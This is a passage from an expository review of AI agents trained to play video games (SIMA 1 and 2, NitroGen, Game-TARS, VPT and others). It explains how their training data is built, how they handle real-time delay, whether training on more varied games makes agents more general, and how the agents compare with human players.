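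The other method uses two people. The setter watches the game and gives instructions, and the solver controls the character. Because the setter says "pick the raspberries" before the solver acts, the solver's actions are a response to the instruction. This method takes more labour per hour of play, which is presumably why the team use both. They also record people attempting set tasks, such as "craft a stone axe", from a prepared starting point.

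Next, the team divide most of the recordings into spans, which are short stretches of play, each with one instruction, the frames the player saw and the actions they took. The team also filter out poor recordings, adjust how much each game and dataset contributes, and use Gemini models to add more descriptions.

These spans contain no reasoning or dialogue, because people don't normally explain themselves while they play. The team therefore create what they call bridge data. They choose a relatively small number of good examples from all the training games and have Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue, both of which must fit what is visible from the character's position. In the raspberry example, Gemini might add a private note that there are red berries on the bush to the left, and a message to the user once the character has picked them. Some examples show the player correcting a mistake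 or following several instructions in a row. Others include moments after the task when the player presses nothing, so that the agent learns to stop.

Fine-tuning a model only on games can damage its other abilities. The SIMA 2 team therefore mix in ordinary Gemini data, which they describe as crucial for preserving the model's vision, dialogue and reasoning. SIMA 2 follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese although all its game data is in English, which is one sign that the mixing worked.

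The last stage is reinforcement learning. Each task consists of a starting state, an instruction and a verification function. The team put contractors into random game states and asked them to explore and suggest tasks. It also ran the verification functions over existing recordings of human play. When a function detected a success, such as a message that the player had collected wood, the team paired that moment with a nearby game state to make a new task. It then removed tasks that a person could not complete within the time limit. The agent also gets rewards for correctly answering questions about screenshots.

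This practice comes last, so the agent can already earn rewards often enough to learn from them. The team say human recordings are crucial for teaching low-level control, so SIMA 2 still depends heavily on people playing the games.

### What SIMA 1 did differently

Abi Raad and colleagues built SIMA 1 from two pretrained vision models rather than a general language model. One model matches images to text in fine detail and the other predicts video, and the team trained both further on game data. Newly trained networks combined the models' output with the instruction and a memory of earlier moments to produce the next eight keyboard and mouse actions. The team trained the agent by behaviour cloning, with the added task of predicting whether it had reached its goal. The agent mostly learned instructions that take less than about ten seconds to carry out.

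The first SIMA agent learned language only from descriptions of gameplay, so it had no way to learn the meaning of a word that never appeared in them. SIMA 2 is built on Gemini, which had already learned what colour tomatoes are, so it can follow an instruction to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato".

SIMA 1 also had a tendency that is common in agents trained on human play, which is to do whatever players usually do in a given scene and pay too little attention to the instruction. Abi Raad and colleagues countered this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation:

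π_CFG = π(image, language) + λ(π(image, language) − π(image, ·))

Here π stands for the scores the network gives the possible actions before converting the scores into probabilities. The first term, π(image, language), contains the scores when the network receives both the picture and the instruction, and the last term, π(image, ·), contains the scores when it receives only the picture. The difference between them is the effect of the instruction. The number λ controls how much of that effect to add a second time. If λ is 0, the agent behaves as usual.

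Suppose the character faces a tree with a workbench next to it, and the instruction is "use the workbench". With the instruction, the network gives "attack" a score of 2.0 and "use" a score of 1.8. Without it, the scores are 2.5 and 0.8, because players who face trees usually chop them. The instruction lowers "attack" by 0.5 and raises "use" by 1.0. With λ = 1, the agent adds these changes again and gets 1.5 for "attack" and 2.8 for "use". If these were the only two options, the probability of using the workbench would rise from 45% to 79%.

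The method needs no extra training data, but the agent has to compute two sets of scores for every decision. The method also can't help with an instruction that the network hasn't learned to follow, because the two sets of scores would be nearly the same.

### Thinking aloud, and the problem of repeated actions

The ByteDance Seed team doubts that anyone can accurately reconstruct a player's reasoning afterwards. For Game-TARS, the team asked players to think aloud while playing, at three or more key moments a minute. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model cleaned it up and matched each thought to the action it explained.

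Some players stopped playing while they talked, so much of the reasoning was attached to moments when nothing happened. In a later training stage, ByteDance Seed looked for moments where the model failed to predict the player's action without reasoning, and had it write a thought before trying again. They kept the thought only if the new prediction matched the player's action. This method selects thoughts that are useful for choosing an action, whether or not the player had them. SIMA 2's bridge data serves much the same purpose, so the disagreement about whether reasoning can be reconstructed may matter less than it appears.

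Games also contain a great deal of repetition. A player who runs across a field holds down W for seconds at a time, and in ByteDance Seed's recordings more than 90% of actions are the same as the one before. A model can therefore score very well in training by repeating its last action, and then run into the first wall it meets. ByteDance Seed reduce the weight of repeated actions in training:

ωₜ = γᵏ⁻¹, with γ = 1/2

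Here k is the number of steps the player has repeated the same action so far. The first step counts fully, the second counts half, the third a quarter, and so on. Holding W for 20 steps therefore counts as slightly less than two steps, and the step when the player lets go counts as one.

Yue and colleagues suggest that larger models and more data reduce the problem too. They gave their models the correct history of past actions but replaced some of the frames with frames from other scenes in the same game. If a model is only copying its past actions, its predictions should hardly change. Predictions generally changed more in larger models and in models trained on more data, except when there was very little data. Mismatched frames could also change a model's predictions for bad reasons, so this evidence is indirect, but it does show that the larger models were using the frames more.

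A person also watched the agent play, took over when it got stuck, and then handed back control. These corrections made up less than 1% of the data. They gave the agent examples to copy in situations that the human players had avoided.

### Getting actions from internet video

The internet has far more gameplay video than any laboratory could pay for, but most of it doesn't record which buttons the player pressed. Baker and colleagues built an inverse dynamics model for Minecraft that infers each missing action from the frames before and after it. If the view swings right between two frames, the player almost certainly moved the mouse to the right. Inferring a past action this way is much easier than predicting the player's next one, because it doesn't require inferring the player's goal.

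Video PreTraining (VPT) recorded contractors playing Minecraft and trained its best inverse dynamics model, which infers a player's actions from video, on 1,962 hours of these recordings. On recordings it had not seen, the model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy and predicted mouse movements with an R² of 0.97, where 1 would mean that it accounted for all the variation. VPT also found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video online and cut this to about 70,000 hours by removing other game modes and videos with overlays such as the player's face. Labelling these videos with the model produced roughly 35 times as much training data as the contractors had provided.

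An agent trained on these labels learned to chop trees and make planks, tasks on which reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress. But it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour on average, compared with 5.44 for the human contractors. After further training with reinforcement learning, it got as far as making diamond tools.

In NitroGen, Magne and colleagues read many of the players' actions directly from video. Some players overlay their videos with a small picture of a gamepad whose buttons light up as the player presses them. The researchers collected 71,000 hours of these videos. Their software finds the gamepad by comparing sample frames with about 300 pictures of controllers, and a network then detects the button presses and joystick positions from each pair of consecutive frames. They trained this network on eight million artificial examples, made by pasting gamepads with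 random buttons pressed onto game footage.

To check the labels, they recorded people playing six games and compared the network's readings with the true inputs. The joystick readings had an average R² of 0.84, and the button readings were correct in 96% of frames. The button figure may slightly overstate the network's accuracy, since any one button is unpressed most of the time. They then discarded stretches in which the player did nothing for more than half of the steps, because a model trained on everything did nothing too often. This left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. They also covered the gamepad in the training frames, because otherwise the model could have read the player's inputs from it.

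NitroGen's training data includes far more titles than SIMA 2's, but they are not a random sample. Action role-playing games make up 35% of the hours, and little of the data comes from games that people play with a keyboard. It therefore covers poorly the building and management games that dominate SIMA 2's training.

In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) try to extend the inverse dynamics approach to any game played with a keyboard and mouse. They trained a single model on several games at once, and on most measures it did better than separate models trained on individual games. The model predicts each key press together with its exact time, so it doesn't have to output "nothing happened" many times a second. They used it to label 1,055 hours of YouTube videos from 20 games.

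The labels are much less reliable when the game is new to the model. In Battlefield 6, which it had not trained on, the model got 48% of key presses right, and the scale of its mouse movements was off by a factor of about three. A short sample of labelled play from the game almost entirely corrected the scale but raised key-press accuracy only to 53%. In an unfamiliar 2D game, the model got 28% of key presses right. These labels may still be good enough for learning general patterns of movement, but NitroGen's overlays seem a safer source where they exist.

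*A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* describes a method that uses no action labels for most of training. Pantograph, a company that works on robotics models, published it in July 2026 along with Pan, a Minecraft model with four billion parameters. Alex, one of the company's founders, said in an online discussion that the training data was about 500,000 hours of video.

The method uses a later frame of a video as the goal for the earlier part. If a player ends up beside a finished wall, the frame with the wall becomes the goal and the footage before it becomes an example of how to reach it, even if the player was trying to build something else. From many such examples, the model learns to estimate roughly how likely a player is to reach a given goal from a given frame. It can also learn which frames tend to come next when a player is heading for that goal. Neither requires knowing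 which buttons the player pressed.

Pantograph then use a smaller dataset that includes actions to teach the model how to produce the changes that make the goal more likely. This is much easier, because if the model already predicts that standing closer to the wall with a stone block in hand improves the chances of finishing it, it only has to learn which keys lead there. The chances also depend on the player, since an expert is more likely to finish the wall than a beginner, so Pantograph have the model estimate the player's skill from the rest of the video.

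Pan can fight monsters, search for particular objects and build structures to match a goal picture, but so far it only works in Minecraft. The approach is attractive for a company that wants to build robots, because video of people doing things is plentiful but rarely comes with motor commands. Each new body or set of controls would presumably still need some data with actions.

### When the game does not wait

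In a real-time game, every action is based on an observation that is already slightly out of date. In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) use the term "action age" for the time between an observation and the moment the resulting action takes effect. In one of their examples, a model playing Snake correctly decides that turning left is safe, but takes 824 milliseconds to reply. The snake moves every 667 milliseconds, so by then it has gone one square further down, and the turn kills it.

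Abi Raad and colleagues pair each frame with a slightly later action in training. To see why, suppose a player drives a rover at 10 metres a second towards a gap in a wall on the left, and turns left at 1.0 seconds, when the rover reaches the gap. The recording therefore pairs the frame at 1.0 seconds with the action "left".

Suppose a model learns from this pair, and each command arrives 0.3 seconds after the frame it is based on was captured. The model copies the human perfectly, outputting "left" for the frame that shows the rover at the gap. But the command arrives at 1.3 seconds, when the rover is 3 metres past the gap, so the rover hits the wall.

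The solution is to pair the action at 1.0 seconds with the frame from 0.7 seconds, which shows the rover 3 metres before the gap, so the model learns to choose "left" at that point. During play, the model sees this frame at 0.7 seconds, its command arrives at 1.0 seconds, and the rover turns into the gap.

The shift has to match the real delay. If the command took only 0.1 seconds to arrive, the same model would turn 2 metres too early. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore hold frames and actions in a buffer during play to reproduce the delay from training. With a short shift, the model probably loses little information, because people take time to react, and the player's turn at 1.0 seconds was already a response to something they saw a little earlier. With longer shifts, the model increasingly has to predict events that the frame doesn't show. No shift lets the model respond to an enemy who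 appears after the frame and attacks before the command arrives.

Errors in timing can also come from the recording software. ByteDance Seed found that their recordings logged actions slightly late, so the frame paired with a mouse movement already showed its result. A model trained on such data learns to recognise what the player has just done instead of deciding what to do, so it is of little use in play, when the frame does not yet show the result of the next action. ByteDance Seed corrected the times by matching the cursor's movements on screen to the recorded mouse movements. Choi and colleagues' experiments show how much such a small difference can matter. Their inverse dynamics model, which is meant to identify actions from their results, identified 73% of key presses when it was given the 100 milliseconds of video after the action, and 39% when it was not.

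Chunks of actions help with delay as well, because the agent can carry out the rest of one chunk while it computes the next. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) gives the conditions for this to work without gaps. The actions still waiting when the model starts computing must last at least as long as the computation, and so must the new chunk. If each action lasts 200 milliseconds and the model needs 600, at least three actions must be waiting, and the model must return at least three more. However, the agent reacts more slowly, because the new actions begin only after the waiting ones have finished. In this example, it can't respond to anything in the latest frame for at least 600 milliseconds.

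None of these techniques can make up for a very slow model. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per reply, against Jev, a simpler model that took about half a second. Both played six simple games from text descriptions. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six when the games paused for each decision, but when they kept running, it averaged 1.5 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. *Orak* (2025) has a similar result for older models in StarCraft, where every model scored zero at the original difficulty when the game did not pause.

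Designers therefore have to trade a model's knowledge against its speed. Yue and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, and even the largest, with 1.2 billion parameters, can process 40 frames a second on a single consumer graphics card. But it follows only simple instructions that resemble those in its training. SIMA 2 uses Flash-Lite, a light version of Gemini, and can also call on larger Gemini models for harder reasoning. NitroGen avoids the trade-off by pausing the game. So does the system that collects example play in *Apprentice* (2026), which advances the game by 50 milliseconds at a time and pauses it while the model runs. Pausing is a reasonable way to collect demonstrations, but an agent that has only played this way has not practised acting in real time.

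## Does training on more varied games make an agent more general?

The usual argument for variety is that it makes memorising harder and general habits more useful. An agent that has only played Valheim can do well by memorising things true only of that game, such as where the crafting menu appears. If it has to do well in a hundred games, it gains more from habits that work in most of them.

Imagine a very large collection of possible worlds, and a probability distribution p that gives the chance of an agent ending up in each of them. Let V(π, W) be the success rate of agent π in world W. A general agent has a high average over the whole distribution:

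J(π) = E[V(π, W)], where W ~ p

*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) sets a training goal of this kind. It contrasts this goal with adding more tasks inside one fixed world, which makes the agent better in that world but generally doesn't prepare it for others.

Nobody can train an agent in every possible world, so researchers train it in n of them and measure its average there:

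Jₙ(π) = (V(π, W₁) + … + V(π, Wₙ)) / n

The difference Jₙ − J is the generalisation gap, or how much worse the agent does on average across all worlds than in the ones it trained in. Suppose the training worlds are random draws from p, and training amounts to choosing the best of K candidate agents. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then says with 95% confidence that

gap ≤ √(ln(20K) / 2n)

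The limit on the gap shrinks as n grows, but slowly. Halving it takes four times as many worlds.

### Why seven games are few

With a million candidate agents, the limit on the drop in success rate is 0.03 for 10,000 worlds, 0.09 for 1,000 and 0.29 for 100. SIMA 2 trained in ten worlds if we count the research environments, which gives a limit of 0.92. If we count only its seven commercial games, the limit is 1.10, which guarantees nothing because a success rate can't fall by more than 1.

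This formula is very pessimistic. Neural networks have far more than a million possible settings and usually generalise much better than such worst-case limits suggest. But a simpler calculation also shows how easily a small set of games can miss something. Suppose one game in ten has some feature, such as gravity that changes from place to place. If researchers pick seven games at random, there is a 48% chance that none has it. With ten games the chance is 35%, and with 100 it is about 0.003%.

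DeepMind didn't pick its games at random, and most of them are about gathering resources and building. The argument therefore supports the narrower conclusion that SIMA 2 should generalise best to other games of that kind.

Research on AI agents that use software tools gives some idea of how many environments an agent may need to become more general. *Agent-World* (2026) trained such agents in up to about 2,000 environments. Their average score in four test areas rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with all of them. The score was still near the low end with 10 environments, then rose sharply between 10 and 100 and again between 100 and 500. These environments were not games, so the numbers may not carry over.

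If agents like SIMA 2 do well in new games, much of that ability must come from something other than the number of games they trained on. It may come from the variety within each game, which is large for scenery but small for menus and rules. It may also come from pretraining, since SIMA 2's underlying model, Gemini, had already learned from pictures and descriptions of far more places than any game contains. Lumine learned to play mainly in one game but can still play others, which suggests that variety within a game and pretraining can together help an agent considerably in new games.

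### Evidence from generated levels

The clearest support for the statistical argument comes from games whose levels an algorithm can generate without limit. In OpenAI's Procgen (2019), a purpose-built set of sixteen small 2D games, agents trained on few levels did well on those and much worse on new ones, but the gap narrowed as the number of training levels grew. DeepMind's XLand (2021) generated 3D worlds with varied layouts and goals, and its agents could play some kinds of game left out of their training. But Abi Raad and colleagues describe such tasks as having "shared underlying principles", which two commercial games may not have.

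*Stack more levels* (2026) runs a Procgen-style experiment on Super Mario levels. It gave every agent the same amount of practice, spread over between 100 and 50,000 levels, then tested the agents on 1,000 new ones. An agent that mainly runs won 9.1% of the new levels after training on 100 levels, 46.2% after 1,000, 63.0% after 10,000 and 64.8% after 50,000. An agent that collects coins improved from 20.2% to 85.5% over the same range.

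A third agent, which goes after enemies, reached 82.3% with 10,000 levels but only 68.0% with 50,000. The paper suggests that with so many levels the agent visited each one less often, and that fighting may take more practice than running. So there can be too much variety for a given amount of training.

These results are strong evidence that training on more levels helps an agent play new levels of the same game. But a new Mario level has the same controls, enemies and physics as the old ones, so we can infer little from these results about whether practice in Valheim helps in Space Engineers.

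### One agent for all games, or one for each

Abi Raad and colleagues tested whether training on more varied games makes an agent more general when they built SIMA 1. They trained one agent on all their environments except Wobbly Life and the mining game Hydroneer. They then trained a specialist on each of the seven environments where they could measure success, which were four commercial games and three research environments. Each specialist had the same design and pretrained vision models as the first agent, but learned to act only from recordings of its own environment.

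The generalist beat the specialist in all seven environments, by 67% on average. This is a relative figure, so if a specialist completed 30% of its tasks, a generalist that did 67% better would complete about 50%. Since the average gives each environment equal weight, a single environment where the specialist did very badly could raise it considerably.

Abi Raad and colleagues ran a permutation test for each environment, shuffling the labels "generalist" and "specialist" among the task scores many times to see how often chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one. The largest of the seven p-values was 0.036, two were as low as 0.0002, and the other four lay between 0.001 and 0.008. All seven remain significant after Holm's correction for running seven tests at once.

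This is good evidence of positive transfer, in which training in some games improves performance in another. But it covers only familiar games, because the generalist had trained in all seven. To test unfamiliar games, the team trained more agents, each with one game left out of its training, and tested each agent in the game it had missed.

These leave-one-out agents almost always did better than an agent that received no instructions, and in some environments they matched or beat the specialist trained there. They could follow general instructions such as "go down the hill". They could also grab an object of a given colour, since colours are the same across games and most games use the left mouse button to grab or interact. But they fell short on skills specific to one game.

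Even when a leave-one-out agent and a specialist had similar scores, they tended to succeed at different things. The specialist was better at interactions specific to the game and worse at common skills that the other agent had practised in many games. A single success rate doesn't show this difference, because an agent could match the specialist in Valheim by walking and turning more reliably, without being able to use a workbench.

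The leave-one-out agents did especially well in WorldLab, but a larger share of its tests cover general skills such as recognising colours. The WorldLab specialist was also at a disadvantage because some of its training recordings came from older versions of the environment.

The leave-one-out agents also had the advantage of using the main agent's vision models. The team had already fine-tuned these on recordings from some of the environments, so some agents were tested in environments where they had never acted but which their vision models had been tuned on. The vision models had not been tuned on Goat Simulator 3, and the leave-one-out agent still did about as well there as the specialist. This shows that the transfer doesn't depend entirely on vision models tuned on the test game. But the team had relatively little data for Goat Simulator 3, so its specialist was probably easy to match.

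### What happens without pretraining or language

Abi Raad and colleagues measured how much pretraining contributed by replacing the pretrained vision models with one trained from scratch. The resulting agent did clearly worse overall (p < 0.001), but in three of the seven environments the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.14, 0.244 and 0.052). SIMA 1's pretrained parts only handled vision, so this experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the much broader knowledge that SIMA 2 gets from Gemini.

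Another agent, trained without language input, had to guess from the picture what a player would probably do. It did very badly in every environment. On a separate set of No Man's Sky tasks, it succeeded 11% of the time, against 34% for the full agent. This matters for the transfer results because it means an agent can't do well on these tests just by picking up the general habits of game players. Turning off classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the effect of the instruction, also lowered the full agent's success in the research environments, but it still did better than the agent without language.

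### A thousand games instead of ten

NitroGen's training data covers more than 1,000 games, which is much closer to the large n that the statistical argument requires, but the hours are unevenly spread. Magne and colleagues report that 846 games have more than one hour of video, 91 have more than 100, and 15 have more than 1,000. Those 15 games therefore supply at least 15,000 of the 40,000 hours.

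Without further training, NitroGen completed a fair number of tasks in 2D and 3D games of several genres. It did about equally well in games with fixed layouts, which it might have memorised, and in games that generate a new layout each time. This is encouraging, but as with Mario, it shows generalisation to new levels rather than to new games.

To test how well a model adapts to a new game, researchers pretrained it on data from every game except one, then fine-tuned it on a limited amount of data from that game. For comparison, they trained an identical network from scratch on the same fine-tuning data with the same amount of compute. They tested two games this way. In a roguelike (a game with randomly generated levels) seen from above at an angle, the pretrained model completed 10% more tasks on average than the one trained from scratch. In a 3D action role-playing game, it completed 25%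 more.

With 30 hours of data from the role-playing game, the benefit depended heavily on the type of task:

| Type of task | Relative gain from pretraining | If the model trained from scratch succeeded 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Combat | 52% | 61% |
| Navigation | 25% | 50% |
| Mechanics specific to the game | 5% | 42% |

The last column is an illustration. Magne and colleagues conclude that the model learns common patterns of play that carry over to other games, but still has to learn a game's own mechanics in that game. SIMA 1's leave-one-out agents showed the same result with a different method, different games and a different controller. This is probably the most reliable finding about transfer between games.

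The researchers attribute the smaller gain in the roguelike to its unusual style and mechanics, which are rarer in the training data than those of action role-playing games. If this explanation is right, the agent benefited more from training on many similar games than from training on a wide range of them. Two held-out games are too few to confirm this.

In *Game-TARS*, ByteDance Seed tested whether adding data from other games improved an agent's performance in Minecraft. With Minecraft data, the agent completed 42% of the Minecraft tasks. Adding 200 billion tokens (the small units into which a model's data is divided) from other games raised this to 65%. Adding general image and text data, along with recordings of agents doing other computer work, raised it to 72%.

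The agent acts through raw key presses and mouse movements, which made it possible to combine data from different games. With fewer than ten billion tokens of training data, however, actions based on locating items on the screen worked better, though they are hard to extend to hundreds of titles.

The increase from 42% to 65% is large, and the last seven points came partly from data unrelated to games. But the model had seen plenty of Minecraft in training, so this result also concerns transfer to a familiar game.

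### Variety or just more data?

All three projects increased both the number of games and the amount of training data. SIMA 1's generalist was trained on more games and more recordings than each specialist. NitroGen's model was pretrained on about 1,000 games and 40,000 hours of gameplay, while the model it was compared with was trained on one game and, in the smallest test, 30 hours. Game-TARS added 200 billion tokens of training data along with the new games. Perhaps 40,000 hours of a single action game would have helped NitroGen just as much.

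Part of SIMA 1's 67% could also come from overtrained specialists. Nearly all the agents trained for 1.2 million steps, so each specialist went over its smaller set of recordings many more times than the generalist did. Too much repetition can make a network memorise its data and get worse at everything else. For Goat Simulator 3, Abi Raad and colleagues guarded against this by testing the specialist every 200,000 steps and keeping the best version, which came from step 400,000. They did not do this for the other specialists, some of which may also have performed better earlier in training.

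Each comparison agent also comes from a single training run, and the permutation tests don't account for chance differences between runs. This is a fairly minor problem for the comparison with specialists, since chance could explain that result only if all seven separate training runs had turned out badly. It is more serious for claims about a single environment, such as the leave-one-out result in Goat Simulator 3.

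The effects of variety and of more data can also be confused within a single game. *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) found that pretraining on a battle game's other maps improved predictions on a new map. The pretrained model also had much more data, so the paper does not attribute the improvement to the variety of the maps.

To separate the two, researchers would have to hold the total hours of play constant and vary only the number of games. They might train one agent on 9,000 hours from nine games and another on 9,000 hours from 90 games, and test both on the same new games. If the second agent did better, variety would be the reason. They would also need to:

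- repeat the test with different sets of games, because a lucky choice of nine could matter more than the number;
- train several agents on each set, to average out luck in training;
- start from a pretrained model that knows little about the test games;
- run the reverse test, with the number of games fixed and the hours increasing.

Testing five different numbers of games, with five sets of games for each number and three agents per set, takes 75 training runs before the reverse test. The amount of training required may be why the SIMA 1, NitroGen and Game-TARS reports include no similar experiment. But NitroGen's open dataset has 91 games with over 100 hours each and 15 with over 1,000, which is enough data for the comparison of nine games with 90.

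### The closest experiments so far

Several studies from 2026 hold the amount of training fixed. Ouyang and colleagues' study of Player-1 is the most relevant to open-world games. They gave their agent 25,600 episodes of reinforcement learning, spread over either a few or all of their sixteen purpose-built environments, and tested it on 100 Minecraft tasks. Its success rate was 17.67% before this training, 39.33% after training in two environments, and 51.67% after the same amount of training in all sixteen.

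The difference between two and sixteen environments is about 12 percentage points. With 300 attempts in each case, the margin of error is roughly eight points, so the difference is probably real. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that variety, not just the volume of practice, drives the transfer. In their results, nearly two thirds of the total improvement appeared with only two environments, so both seem to matter.

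It is also unclear whether the agent improved because of the number of environments or because of particular ones. Five of the sixteen environments are about combat. In the main experiment, on a larger set of Minecraft tasks, reinforcement learning raised the same model's success rate at combat from 12.5% to 52.3%, but at harvesting only from 6.6% to 10.4%. An agent that practised only in the five combat environments might have done almost as well. The agent had also seen some Minecraft before, in the human recordings it first trained on.

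*GameSmith* (2026) ran a similar comparison with a language model that learned from competitive games without 3D graphics. With the number of recorded games fixed, going from 4 families of games to 23 raised the model's average score on tests of reasoning and knowledge from 59.1 to 63.5. The largest increase came between 4 and 8 families. With all 29 families included, adding more recordings stopped helping after about 1,000 recordings.

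Another fixed-budget experiment used a world model, a network that predicts what happens after an action. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) trained one on small puzzle games with unfamiliar rules. With similar total amounts of data, training on twenty games with few recordings each mostly gave better results than training on fewer games with more recordings each. They ran this comparison once, with five held-out games.

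Their main experiment shows the limits of such pretraining. When they froze the pretrained model, it learned to predict few of the rules in a new game. When they let it keep learning from each step of a human's recorded play, it predicted half of the rules fairly accurately after seeing each one applied 36 times or fewer. Varied training may prepare a model to learn a new game's rules, but the model still has to learn them. Most agents in this field have frozen weights, so they can pick up new rules only from their instructions and recent memory.

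Robotics research also suggests that more varied training data helps. *RynnValue* (2026) trained a model to estimate how a robot's task is progressing. Adding recordings of the same tasks soon stopped reducing the model's errors, but adding a similar number from more tasks kept reducing them. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) pretrained a robot model on between 100 and 5,000 hours of first-person video of people, and found that extra hours helped more when the range of tasks and scenes also grew.

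*One Policy, Many Bodies* (2026) found a limit to the benefit of training on more bodies, using simulated teams that carry objects together. With the same training schedule, success with unfamiliar bodies rose from 78.0% after training on 20 bodies to 89.8% after training on 320, but was no higher after training on 640. The paper suggests that the fixed schedule left too little practice with each body. *Stack more levels* offers the same explanation for its weaker result with 50,000 levels.

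Together, these studies make it likely that variety has a benefit separate from that of quantity. None of them shows how large that benefit is for commercial open-world games, where adding a game changes the art, rules and controls all at once.

### Which kinds of variety help

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, tested which skills carry over to new games. They had an AI system write small games in Roblox, an online platform for user-made games, along with programs that played them expertly. They then trained seven copies of a model on different combinations of three kinds of game: combat, traversal (running and jumping over obstacles), and dodging. Every copy trained for the same number of steps. The tests were three games in a different engine, each of which mainly needed one of the skills. A perfect score is 1:

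| Training games | Shooting monsters | Obstacle course | Surviving attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat | 0.722 | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.299 |
| Traversal | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.139 | 0.118 |
| Dodging | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.744 | 0.248 |
| Combat and traversal | 0.985 | 0.370 | 0.118 | 0.491 |
| Combat and dodging | 0.991 | 0.014 | 0.812 | 0.606 |
| Traversal and dodging | 0.000 | 0.233 | 0.427 | 0.220 |
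| All three | 0.969 | 0.288 | 0.428 | 0.562 |
| None (random actions) | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.088 | 0.032 |

Without combat training, the model scored zero at shooting monsters, whatever other skills it had practised, including jumping. Results were similar in the other two games, where scores were close to random without the relevant kind of training.

Yet combat training worked better when mixed with other practice, as the argument for variety predicts. A model that trained only on combat scored 0.722 at shooting monsters, while models that spent half of their game practice on something else scored 0.985 and 0.991. Each score comes from only ten attempts, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

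However, adding traversal training to combat and dodging cut the score for surviving attacks from 0.812 to 0.428, because the model had learned to keep moving forward and fell sooner. The model trained on all three therefore had a lower average score than the one trained only on combat and dodging. The conflict that Yi and colleagues found between steering games evidently occurs in 3D as well.

Such conflicts may fade at a larger scale. *SCOPE* (2026), which trained a world model on footage from shooting games, found that visual differences between games caused interference with only a few titles, but not with seven titles from three series. The full set also had more footage, so again either variety or quantity may have solved the problem.

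Liu and colleagues also give a reason not to judge training data by its size. Their full model, trained on 150 hours of play in Roblox and Minecraft, averaged 0.640 on five games in the unfamiliar engine. NitroGen, trained on 40,000 hours, scored 0.064, and Pixels2Play, trained on more than 8,300, scored 0.037. The comparison puts NitroGen at a disadvantage because it can't read instructions, and the three systems started from different pretrained models. But Liu and colleagues chose their training games by estimating how often popular games and existing tests require each skill, and that seems to have made up for having far fewer hours of video.

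A robotics experiment shows the same pattern with scenes and objects. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) found that practising with one object in more scenes raised success in new scenes by up to 36.5 percentage points, but made the robot worse with new objects than it had been before practising. Practising with more objects improved its success with new ones, but only once there were eight.

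If games work the same way, the number of titles is a poor measure of variety. Adding another factory-building game to SIMA 2's training would probably help it play other factory-building games but do little for its driving.

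## How well do trained agents do in familiar games and in new ones?

In the games and research environments where it trained, SIMA 2 succeeds about twice as often as SIMA 1 and comes close to experienced human players. The results were much the same on tasks that human raters judged and tasks that a program checked, so the improvement is unlikely to come from a quirk of one scoring method.

How close SIMA 2 comes to human performance depends on how much time the human players get. The human baseline comes from players who already knew each game from recording training data for it. They attempted the same tasks as the agent, and the team reports their success with and without the agent's time limits.

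The untimed score shows roughly how many of the tasks an experienced player can do at all, while the timed score also depends on speed. People lost time because the equipment was delayed, they weren't paying attention at the start, and they couldn't work the controls as fluently as the agent. If a task allows three seconds to open a map, someone who spends two of them reading the instruction will probably fail. The untimed score therefore seems a better measure of human skill, but using it necessarily widens the gap between agent and human, and is a little unfair to SIMA 2, which always had to meet the time limits.

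People also had a small advantage in chains of instructions, because they saw all the steps at the start.

SIMA 2's performance varies widely between skills, which the averages don't show. It is nearly as good as people at handling objects and at interacting with machines and characters, but it is further behind them in resource gathering and combat. The SIMA Team attributes the combat result partly to the fine control that fighting and hunting require. To hunt a deer in Valheim, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind and strike quickly. If the deer bolts, the chase takes split-second decisions and some luck. People did much better at combat without the time limits, so the limits account for part of the difficulty. The weakness in resource gathering is more surprising. Most of SIMA 2's training games are about gathering resources, so a lack of practice is probably not the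 cause.

### Games SIMA 2 had never played

The team kept ASKA and Minecraft out of training. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by over 10% (presumably percentage points) in each. In ASKA, SIMA 1 could do little more than open the map or pick up an object right beside it. It had come across campfires in other games but struggled to find one in ASKA because they look different there. SIMA 2 looked around, noted that something in the distance might be a campfire, walked over and reported that it had found one. It could also use unfamiliar menus by reading the button labels.

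The Minecraft test used 50 kinds of task from MineDojo, each with 15 starting configurations. SIMA 1 completed tasks of only two kinds, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 kinds, including harvesting coal and logs and fighting zombies and skeletons.

This does not mean that SIMA 2 has a success rate of 52%. The count seems to include any kind of task that the agent completed at least once. Suppose an agent has just a 5% chance of success on every attempt. Its chance of completing a given kind of task at least once in 15 attempts is

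1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54

so on average it would manage about 27 of the 50. SIMA 2's true success rate must be higher than 5%, given its lead over SIMA 1. But 26 out of 50 tells us more about the breadth of its abilities than about their reliability.

For comparison, the team recruited people who played video games but had never played ASKA or Minecraft. The players received written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics, and the team measured only their first attempts. They succeeded at roughly 32% of a sample of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of 16 Minecraft tasks, so the tasks are evidently hard for beginners. The 19% is not comparable to SIMA 2's 26 out of 50, because the first is a success rate and the second is a count of kinds of task.

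The SIMA Team warns against drawing strong conclusions from direct comparisons between people and agents, because the two tended to fail for different reasons. People more often ran out of time, while agents explored badly. Another minute would help a slow player who knows what to do, but it might not help an agent that is searching in the wrong place.

Counting only first attempts matters even more, because people learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks, after which the team no longer considered them beginners. SIMA 2's weights stay fixed while it plays, so it can't improve in the same way. Even if it is about level with a person in the first few minutes of a new game, it may not keep up for an hour.

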